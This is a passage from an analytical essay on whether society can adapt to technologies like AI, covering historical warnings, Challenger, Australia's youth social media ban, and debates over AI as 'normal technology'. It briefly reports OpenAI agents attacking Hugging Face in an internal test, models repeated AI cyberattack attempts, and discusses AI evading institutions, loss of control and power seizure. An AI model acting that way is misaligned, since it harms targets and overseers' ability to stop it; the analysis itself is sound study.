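Lists of panics leave out the warnings that proved right, such as those about leaded petrol, so they make warnings look wrong more often than they were. They also leave out Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

A fairer method is to start with the alleged false alarms and check them. In 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues checked 88 in health and environmental regulation and found only four cases in which a government had clearly regulated something harmless. Their test was strict, since they did not count scares that never led to regulation or cases that scientists were still arguing about. They also studied hazards such as chemicals, and warnings about those are easier to check than a claim that novels corrupt the young.

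In one of Dossier's own examples, people got used to a technology partly because they changed the rules. Cheap cameras let strangers take and sell pictures of anyone. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled that Abigail Roberson could not stop a company from printing her portrait on flour advertisements. The public was outraged, and the next year the state made it illegal to use a person's picture for advertising without consent.

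### The Year 2000 problem and the ozone layer

People also forget how much work it took to prevent a disaster. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the faults. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a myth.

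Critics of the repairs had some evidence, since countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers, started late with remedies that others had already worked out, and bought software that its makers had already fixed.

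Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it also works only if someone notices the failure. In January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, in northern England, began to miscalculate pregnant women's ages, and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until May. By then more than 150 women had received wrong results, and four who had been told their risk was low gave birth to babies with the syndrome. Repairing the large shared systems was probably worth the money, though much of the checking in small firms probably wasn't. We can't be sure of either, because we can't observe what would have happened without that work.

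The evidence is much better for the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut the gases, and they later tightened the agreement. The amount of CFCs in the air has been falling since the 1990s, and a United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

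In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had acted and production of these gases had grown by 3 percent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two thirds of its ozone, and people in Washington got sunburnt in about five minutes. The simulation probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, because people would surely have acted before 2065. But scientists understand the chemistry and can measure the gases and the ozone, so they don't have to infer from the absence of disaster that the treaty worked.

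### Social media, the disputed case

Dossier counts social media among the panics that are over, although researchers still disagree about whether it harms young people. In US government surveys, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Much else happened in those years, including the pandemic, so the timing alone is weak evidence that social media caused the rise.

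Two better-designed studies partly support him. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had it with students who didn't have it yet. They found that mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to stay off Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that they became slightly happier. Neither study covered young teenagers, and the Facebook of 2004 had little in common with TikTok.

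Sceptics answer that the link is tiny among teenagers. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 of them and found that digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their wellbeing. Eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link, a comparison that Future repeats. Part of the link may also exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Haidt and others object that such averages combine social media with television, and girls with boys.

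A small average effect can still matter when nearly everyone is exposed. An association that accounts for 0.4 percent of the differences is a correlation of about 0.06. If it were entirely causal and one teenager in ten were depressed, raising every teenager's use by one standard deviation (the gap between average and fairly high use) would raise the share who are depressed from 10 to about 11 percent. Among a million teenagers, that is more than 10,000 extra cases. If the association isn't causal, the number could be zero. So critics and sceptics can agree on the correlation but disagree about whether to act.

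Australia acted without waiting for them to agree. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. But the first official results are weak. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the eSafety Commissioner, the national online-safety regulator, compares answers from about 800 children aged 10 to 15, and from their parents, just before the ban and three months after it began.

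| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

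Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026) reports that social media use fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, a smaller drop than in account ownership. Sleep, self-esteem and wellbeing did not change. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, the regulator's academic partner, highlights this last figure as the one to remember.

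Independent researchers found much the same. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found no clear evidence of a substantial drop in use. South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reported that about 85 percent of those aged 12 to 15 were still on social media. In a survey of 507 teenagers, *Why Bans Fail* (2026) found that only about 27 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds complied. Industry data showed lower use. Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026) reported that roughly a fifth of those aged 13 to 15 were still using TikTok and Snapchat after two months. The surveys asked about more platforms, which may explain part of the gap.

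So few children lost access that the results provide almost no evidence about whether social media harms them. They are better evidence of how hard it is to change a technology the public has used for nearly twenty years. The shift in what children think their friends do is more encouraging, though the regulator admits publicity around the law may have caused it.

The government responded in June 2026 by saying that it would double the maximum penalty for platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). In November parliament passed a broader law that makes platforms responsible for the safety of their users. The communications minister compared it to compulsory seat belts, as quoted in Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). Industry groups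 complained that the law was too vague and might push platforms to remove too much. The seat belt comparison also suits the ban, because most Americans ignored their belts at first. A bad first three months doesn't show that the ban will fail, and the regulator plans further surveys until late 2027.

### How habit hides risk

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had leaked through. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers at NASA had followed the safety rules and had gradually changed their idea of what was safe. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

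The designers had intended that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damaged ring, calculated that it could lose much more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. When they found damage on later flights, they could treat it as something they already understood. In January 1985, after a launch in unusual cold, they found that gas had blown past a first ring. They accepted this too, partly because the second ring had held. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

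The night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. They couldn't prove that cold was to blame, since rings had also been damaged on warm days. But they had mainly discussed flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at the flights without damage, and found that rings were damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or warmer and on all four colder launches. Dossier's list is selective in the opposite way, since it includes the false alarms and leaves out the true ones.

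Not everyone had grown used to the problem. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe. The decisions are also easier to condemn in hindsight, because engineers on any complicated machine have to accept some faults, and most of those do no harm. Still, NASA repeated the mistake with insulating foam, pieces of which had hit shuttles on many flights before one fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

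NASA's engineers at least had a written design to compare the rings with, while the public usually has only its short memory. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues measured how quickly Americans get used to strange weather, using more than two billion posts on Twitter, whose users are not typical of the public. People commented on temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but less so when the same temperatures came back year after year. They seemed to judge what was normal by roughly the past two to eight years. The tone of their posts still became more negative in extreme temperatures that they had mostly stopped mentioning, so they had got used to the weather without coping with it any better.

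Ecologists call this problem a shifting baseline. The biologist Daniel Pauly named it in 1995, when he noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. People who compare the present only with the recent past can miss a very large change. Suppose losses from online fraud rise by 10 percent every year, and people compare each year with the average of the previous five. Every year will look about a third worse than usual, even after twenty years, when losses will be nearly seven times as high as at the start.

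### Is AI already normal?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, thinks people are taking up generative AI, which produces text, images and code, much as they took up earlier tools. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) calls the process so far "totally normal, and boring even". Hype gets people to experiment. Early adopters show others what is possible, and the others try it and stop using whatever doesn't help them. Most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to learn. Vinsel describes himself as slow to buy new things, but he is already sure that AI is useful for historical research.

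Vinsel's account of adoption is convincing, but he doesn't offer it as proof of safety. People learn little about a tool's slow harms by trying it. Vinsel also notes that some workers use AI because a manager makes them. In those cases, he says, the manager is the one adopting it, and may not have to live with the results.

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, refuses to call AI normal. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI that can't do what its sellers claim, and a year later they described AI as normal technology. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) says she thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised and society has simply become used to the false claims. She also objects that the word "normal" makes AI sound inevitable, when companies and governments are making choices that other people could refuse.

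Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and it mostly fails as a criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that they never meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI and would ideally have called their essay "AI as Technology". A product can also be useful, as Vinsel finds, and still fall short of its advertising. But Watters is right that readers can easily take "ordinary" to mean "acceptable". Dossier does this when it answers those who say social media does harm by pointing out that people now live with it.

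### Telling control from habit

Public calm is weak evidence that a technology is under control, because people calm down whether or not anyone has made it safe. Suppose, for example, that within ten years people stop worrying about 90 percent of the technologies that someone has made safe and 80 percent of the others. If a technology had a 50 percent chance of being safe to begin with, learning that people have stopped worrying about it raises that chance only to 53 percent. An independent count showing that harm per use is falling would be stronger evidence. If harm per use fell for 80 percent of the technologies that someone has made safe but only 20 percent of the others, that evidence alone would raise the chance from 50 to 80 percent.

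Such a count should include the uses that went well, which the first analysis of the shuttle's rings left out. Someone also has to set the acceptable level of harm in advance, or people will change it to fit whatever happens. If the harm falls, it should fall most where people acted to reduce it. The ozone record passes this last test easily, and the Year 2000 repairs pass it only in part. Australia's ban has not yet changed children's access enough for the test to be applied.

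Another sign of control is that people notice when an old danger comes back. Most of the public had long stopped thinking about the ozone layer by 2018, but a few scientists were still measuring the gases that damage it. That year they reported that one of the banned CFCs was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They and others traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again.

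The same tests would apply to an ordinary AI program, such as one that looks for tumours in hospital scans. The hospital would need to know how many tumours the program misses per thousand scans, and to decide before buying it how many misses are too many. To find the misses, the hospital would have to check a sample of the scans that the program had marked as clear. It would also need enough doctors who could still read scans themselves if the program had to be switched off.

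## Is AI changing faster than society can respond?

A hospital needs months to test a program this carefully, and by then the supplier may have replaced it with a newer one. The fourth premise of the case for confidence is that learning keeps pace with the technology. People were comparing the speed of learning with the speed of technological change long before anyone worried about AI.

### Cultural lag, future shock and Teller's two curves

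In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the changes in law and custom it requires. His best example was factory accidents. Dangerous machines spread through American industry from about 1870, but injured workers still had to sue their employers under old common-law rules, and they usually lost. States began passing lasting compensation laws only around 1910. For the forty years in between, workers and their families bore most of the losses themselves.

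Ogburn measured this lag in years, by dating the change in the factories and the change in the law. In a 1957 essay he wrote that anyone who claims a lag has to show that two things used to fit each other, that one then changed earlier or more than the other, and that they now fit worse. The dates are usually easy to find, but how well two things fit is partly a matter of opinion, since a factory owner in 1900 may have thought the old rules fit very well.

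In *Future Shock* (1970), the journalist Alvin Toffler described the stress and confusion of individuals who go through too much change in too short a time. He relied on research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to events in a person's life, such as 100 for the death of a spouse and 50 for marriage. Among more than 2,000 American sailors, those with more points fell ill slightly more often on their next voyage, with a correlation of only about 0.1. The scale didn't measure technological change. Toffler therefore had some evidence that upheaval is bad for people's health, but hardly any that technology was changing too fast for them.

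Astro Teller, the head of Google's research lab X, drew the best-known graph of the problem for the journalist Thomas Friedman, who printed it in *Thank You for Being Late* (2016). The line for technology climbs more and more steeply, and has recently crossed above the gently rising line for people's ability to adapt. Teller guessed that technology now changes fundamentally every five to seven years, while people and institutions need ten to fifteen years to adjust. He wanted people to learn faster and govern better so that they could adapt more quickly.

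Teller had no data behind either line, and the point where they cross is meaningless unless both use the same unit. If one line measures computing power and the other measures laws passed or years of schooling, changing either scale can move the crossing to any date. His guesses in years are more useful because someone can check them for a particular technology and response.

### AI as normal technology

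Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare the speeds much more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of, and they expect its effects to arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so a normal technology can still have large effects and do harm. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarises their view, it is normal for a new technology to create bubbles and monopolies and to destroy some jobs. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, though they present this as the median outcome and admit they can't be sure of it.

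They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption and diffusion follow. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives an example from law. Building the next language model is invention, using it to run a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

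Each stage has its own speed limit. In a World Bank talk that shared the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also suggested how to measure progress at each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Making the product reliable |
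| Adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, safety |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

The need for reliability slows innovation because a program that can do a task often can't do it every time. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work isn't answering exam questions. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

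Adoption is slow because people need time to learn what a tool is good for and when not to trust it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Diffusion takes even longer because many people have to change together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are clear. Factory owners had similar trouble adopting the electric motor.

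The later stages also slow down the earlier ones. Narayanan thinks AI has already learned most of what the internet can teach it and must now learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars, however, took about two decades, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads before they could make the next. Much of what a company knows is secret or unwritten. Learning whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, which society rightly limits.

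The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion in a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on growth to about half a percentage point, raising it from roughly 2 percent a year to 2.5. The gain would be large but slow, leaving people about 22 percent richer after forty years than they would otherwise have been.

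### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified

Many readers assumed the argument depended on AI models ceasing to improve, and interest in it surged in August 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so the evidence for or against their case is how people use AI, not how good a new model is.

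They also insisted that making a capability available (deployment) does not mean that people have taken it up (diffusion). Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included having it type up dictated notes. In 2024, 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

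Narayanan and Kapoor used to think AI felt unusually fast only because people always see the current change as the biggest. They now think the feeling has a real cause. People who got the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become affordable, then started with slow connections and few websites, and learned as prices fell and the web grew. A new AI capability reaches hundreds of millions of people overnight, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this has made diffusion only slightly faster, but it has also removed years in which people used to practise while little was at stake.

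In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor turned to software engineering, where AI has gone furthest, in their essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Narayanan explained in an interview with Persuasion that roughly a third of an engineer's work is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing the code, and a third is delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for the result. AI now writes most of the code, but the number of employed engineers is still growing.

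Suppose a project takes 30 days, with ten each for deciding, coding and delivering. If AI cuts the coding to one day, the project takes 21 days, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Narayanan adds that deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked what would stop AI from taking over those parts as well within three, five or ten years. If AI halved the time they take, the project would take 11 days. Narayanan's division into thirds is rough, but the example shows how much the overall speedup depends on the parts that AI doesn't yet do well.

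His most important qualification concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which do the same in turn. In a keynote in Seoul in July 2026, published in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity, though he wasn't losing sleep over it. The 2025 guide had claimed that the framework would hold even then, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems themselves, but it conceded in a footnote that its view was more likely to be wrong in that case.

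Narayanan told Persuasion that policymakers took well over a decade to start paying attention to social media and will have to respond faster to AI. He argues that normal policy tools can work if people use them sooner.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the two sides can't even agree on what is happening now, and that each grows more certain as evidence comes in. Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, calls the speed of adoption unprecedented. It reports that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only about 7 percent of American firms used AI, and interpreted this as the slow start of an ordinary adoption curve.

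Both findings can be true, because an employee can use a chatbot without the firm changing anything, and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. The first figure measures adoption by individuals, and the second is closer to a measure of diffusion, though even a firm that reports using AI may have reorganised nothing.

How fast AI seems to be spreading also depends on what it is compared with. Americans took up generative AI about twice as readily as personal computers, but computers were expensive and ChatGPT was free. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI may have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, objects that AI has more in common with search engines, social media and smartphones, all of which became widespread within years. It also points out that a survey of adults misses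 AI that runs inside companies' software without anyone typing a question. Better models of adoption might settle some of this, but *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that few researchers have built quantitative ones. One study it cites, from a single American university, found that AI spread 2.34 times as fast as older technologies would suggest.

### Comparing the rates

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the most widely used measure of their capability. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the length of task that a model completes half the time, which they call its time horizon. Use is easier to measure, but counts of weekly users include anyone who asked a single question that week.

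| Measure | Earlier | Later | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of a leading model | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) | About 4.5 months |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 100 million (November 2023) | 800 million (October 2025) | About 8 months |
| Share of American firms using AI | 18 percent | 22 percent, eight months later | About 28 months |

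The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported the share of firms in August 2026, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. That share isn't comparable with the earlier 7 percent, because the Census Bureau had since widened its question to cover AI in any part of a business. The last column is also only a rough comparison, because a share can't exceed 100 percent and so can't keep doubling. Still, capability grew fastest, individual use came next, and firms changed slowest, which is the order Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

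The capability figures are less reliable than they look. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute were close to four months. METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. The newest models exceed that limit, so this measure can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed.

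The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large law can take to apply in full. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, were to apply from August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and lawmakers postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties will therefore start to apply roughly seven years after the Commission proposed the law.

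Other parts of the Act moved faster. The original proposal sorted AI by use, so it had no suitable category for a model with thousands of uses, like ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, and these rules took effect in August 2025. By Ogburn's method that is a lag of 33 months, compared with about forty years for factory accidents, though nobody yet knows how well the new rules fit. The postponement took only about eight months from proposal to law, so European lawmakers can act quickly when enough of them agree.

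The gap worries people because AI can improve a great deal while a law is being passed. Suppose a legislature takes 24 months to pass a law, and the best models can do one-hour tasks when the bill is introduced. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, the best models will be doing tasks of about 11 hours when the law passes. If it doubles every four months, they will be doing 64-hour tasks. The drafters can't know in advance which of these very different systems their law will have to cover.

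In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. With a doubling time of four months, the figures in a yearly report would be too low by a factor of eight just before the next one appeared. Sarma and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on events that would trigger a rethink, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself.

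### Why longer tasks do not mean proportionally more harm

A 64-fold longer time horizon doesn't make AI 64 times more dangerous. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, which real work often lacks. Harm also depends on who can use a model, what they want from it and how well others have protected themselves. If banks block the payments, a model that writes a thousand scam letters in a second may do little more damage than one that writes a hundred.

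Most work also requires far more than a 50 percent success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. A hospital that needs such reliability would have far less use for the agent than its 16-hour time horizon suggests. Ord's model is a simplification, but it fits the large difference between what AI can sometimes do and what it can do reliably.

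An AI agent's unreliability gives less protection against attackers who can try again. Suppose an attack on a computer network would take a skilled person 40 hours, and an agent has a time horizon of eight hours. In Ord's model, the agent succeeds about 3 percent of the time. With a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96 percent, provided the attempts are independent and the defenders don't notice the failures. With a time horizon of one hour, the attack would almost certainly fail however many times the attacker tried. So harm may stay near zero through several doublings of the time horizon and then rise steeply within one or two.

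The speed limit at the innovation stage therefore slows careful hospitals much more than careless criminals. It is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine, but a weaker reason to expect it in crime.

### Harms that need only one user or developer

AI must spread widely to transform the economy, but it can cause some kinds of harm without doing so. One group of criminals with a capable model could shut down a hospital, and one developer could lose control of a model it had never released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks are realised when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

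One critic accepts most of their economics but rejects their conclusion. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he finds that AI's economic effects so far are what one would expect from a normal technology. But he thinks the models' unexpected abilities in hacking and biology make AI different, and that governments should be able to restrict what companies release.

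Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extraordinary measures have serious drawbacks. Stephen Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with their essay, summarises three of them. Such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened yet, limit the freedom of people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer many smaller steps that make society more resilient. For example, a hospital with good backups is safer from attackers, whether or not they use AI.

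Their reply is reasonable about the drawbacks of restriction, but their own theory of slow diffusion weakens it, because resilience also has to diffuse. Suppose someone discovers how to use AI to break into a program that a thousand hospitals use. The attacker has to adopt the method once, while every hospital has to install the repair. If 95 percent do so within a month, 50 are still open to attack. If organisations need decades to change how they work, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, that may reassure people worried about their jobs, but it also means that many organisations may take years to build the defences the two recommend.

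They partly address this point by asking governments to promote diffusion and by discussing why governments have been so reluctant to invest in resilience. There are also limits on how fast attackers can adopt AI. Someone planning to spread a disease needs laboratory skills that can't simply be acquired from a chatbot, and a gang has to learn to use its tools. These limits protect society better against biological attacks than against digital ones, which need no laboratory and can spread from one computer to many.

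### Could AI speed up its own spread?

With earlier technologies, people had to rearrange their work around the machine. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, so firms could skip much of the slow reorganisation that electricity required. A capable enough agent could learn an office's software and habits much as a new employee does. New companies could also build everything around AI and take customers from older ones, which would have to follow or close. Uber grew this way, by ignoring taxi laws that its rivals obeyed.

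There are signs of this in programming. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that products still need a lot of code written by hand, however good the underlying model becomes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events have already proved them wrong, since some companies now write very little code by hand and the programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code. The facts support this criticism about who writes the code, but they don't yet support the larger claim that AI has removed the human bottleneck, because engineers still decide what to build and are responsible for it.

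Programming may also be a poor guide to how quickly other fields will adopt AI. A mistake in code often shows up as soon as someone runs it, and the person who adopts an AI coding tool usually understands it. Courts and hospitals lack both advantages. Safety rules, liability and customers' distrust will still slow their adoption of AI, and many people would want that.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* imagines AI companies automating their own research within a few years, makes a more sweeping objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Such systems might design their own tests, persuade their own customers and get around slow institutions.

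Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks are outside the AI itself, in experiments, regulation and other people's decisions, so a better design can't remove them. They also doubt that AI can yet do research by itself. Kirgis and colleagues, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor published in August 2026, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected the results. This suggests that the agents' judgment about which results to believe lagged behind their technical skill, though two cases are too few to settle much and models have improved since.

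The essay's claims about the limits of AI's abilities have held up less well. It predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) then reported that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interest, so the prediction hasn't strictly failed. But the result is a reason to be less confident that human skill is close to the limit.

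### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount human researchers can do. AI adds only a little to the world's research today. But if it matched all human researchers combined and kept growing, they argue, it could produce a century's worth of new technology in a decade or less. They ask what would happen to human decisions if technology sped up that much.

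"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" asks the reader to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have lasted about 31 hours. People would have had to think about nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and the internet within a few years of each other. But voters and ministers would still have needed the same amount of time to read, argue and sleep. At that speed, the time between the European Union proposing its AI Act and applying the first duties for high-risk systems would bring as much technical change as about 67 years at the old pace.

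The usual answer to such worries is that AI could also help people make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, which they would leave until better AI can advise on them. Other problems can't wait, because early decisions about them would be very hard to reverse. For example, if a small group used advanced AI to seize power, good advice would come too late to help everyone else.

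Their forecast is open to the same doubts as other forecasts of rapid research. More thinking doesn't make cells grow faster or long clinical trials end sooner. The forecast allows for such delays, but it depends on a guess about how much research can go ahead without new experiments. If most of it can't, a century of progress might take several decades.

Governments can also decide far more quickly than usual, at least when a danger is obvious and the remedy is mostly money. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over COVID-19. But Congress was largely dealing with one emergency. If ten had arrived in the same period, legislators couldn't have set aside all their other work for each one.

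Narayanan partly agrees. He told Persuasion that if the transformation came within a year or two, the normal tools of policy would go "out the window because nothing can happen fast enough". He rejects the forecast, but he doesn't claim that ordinary adaptation would cope if it came true. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast AI will change the world, rather than how fast people can respond.

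### Why matching the pace may not be enough

Even a society that improved its safeguards exactly as fast as AI improved could remain in danger. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this with a simple formula,

*G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>,

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap *G* widens. But if *G* was already too large, keeping it the same leaves people unsafe.

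Suppose that criminals using AI can find 100 serious flaws in a country's computer systems each year, and its engineers can find and repair 60 of them in time, leaving 40 open. If each side can then handle 100 more flaws a year, 40 still remain open. If each side instead doubles its capacity, 80 remain open, even though both have improved at the same rate. To repair all 200 flaws that the criminals can now find, the engineers would have to go from 60 to 200, so for a time they must improve much faster than the criminals.

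A delay has a similar effect. Safeguards that always trailed AI by exactly a year would improve at the same rate as AI. But if the relevant capability doubled every four months, they would always be designed for systems with an eighth of the capability people were facing. If it doubled every seven months, the fraction would be a little under a third.

Slower safeguards can also be good enough if they start with a wide margin. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, and that there is no agreed scale for either quantity, so nobody can use the formula to tell when a society has become unsafe. One has to judge particular systems by what they can do, how soon someone would notice a failure and whether that person could still stop it. An engineer who can disconnect a program from the power grid in ten seconds may be able to cope with it improving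 every month, but if she can't disconnect it, even the current version is a problem.

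## How well has society adapted to AI so far?

People have had four years to respond to generative AI since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, long enough to test some of the optimists' premises on AI itself. Five areas have enough of a record to ask when a capability became available, when it first caused harm, how people responded, and whether the harm then fell. The dates in the table are approximate because the capabilities arrived gradually.

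| Area | Capability available | Early harm | Main response | Has the harm fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 2022–23 | January 2024 | State laws, limits on chatbots | Nobody can measure it well |
| Education | November 2022 | Within weeks | More supervised exams | Yes in exams, unknown for learning |
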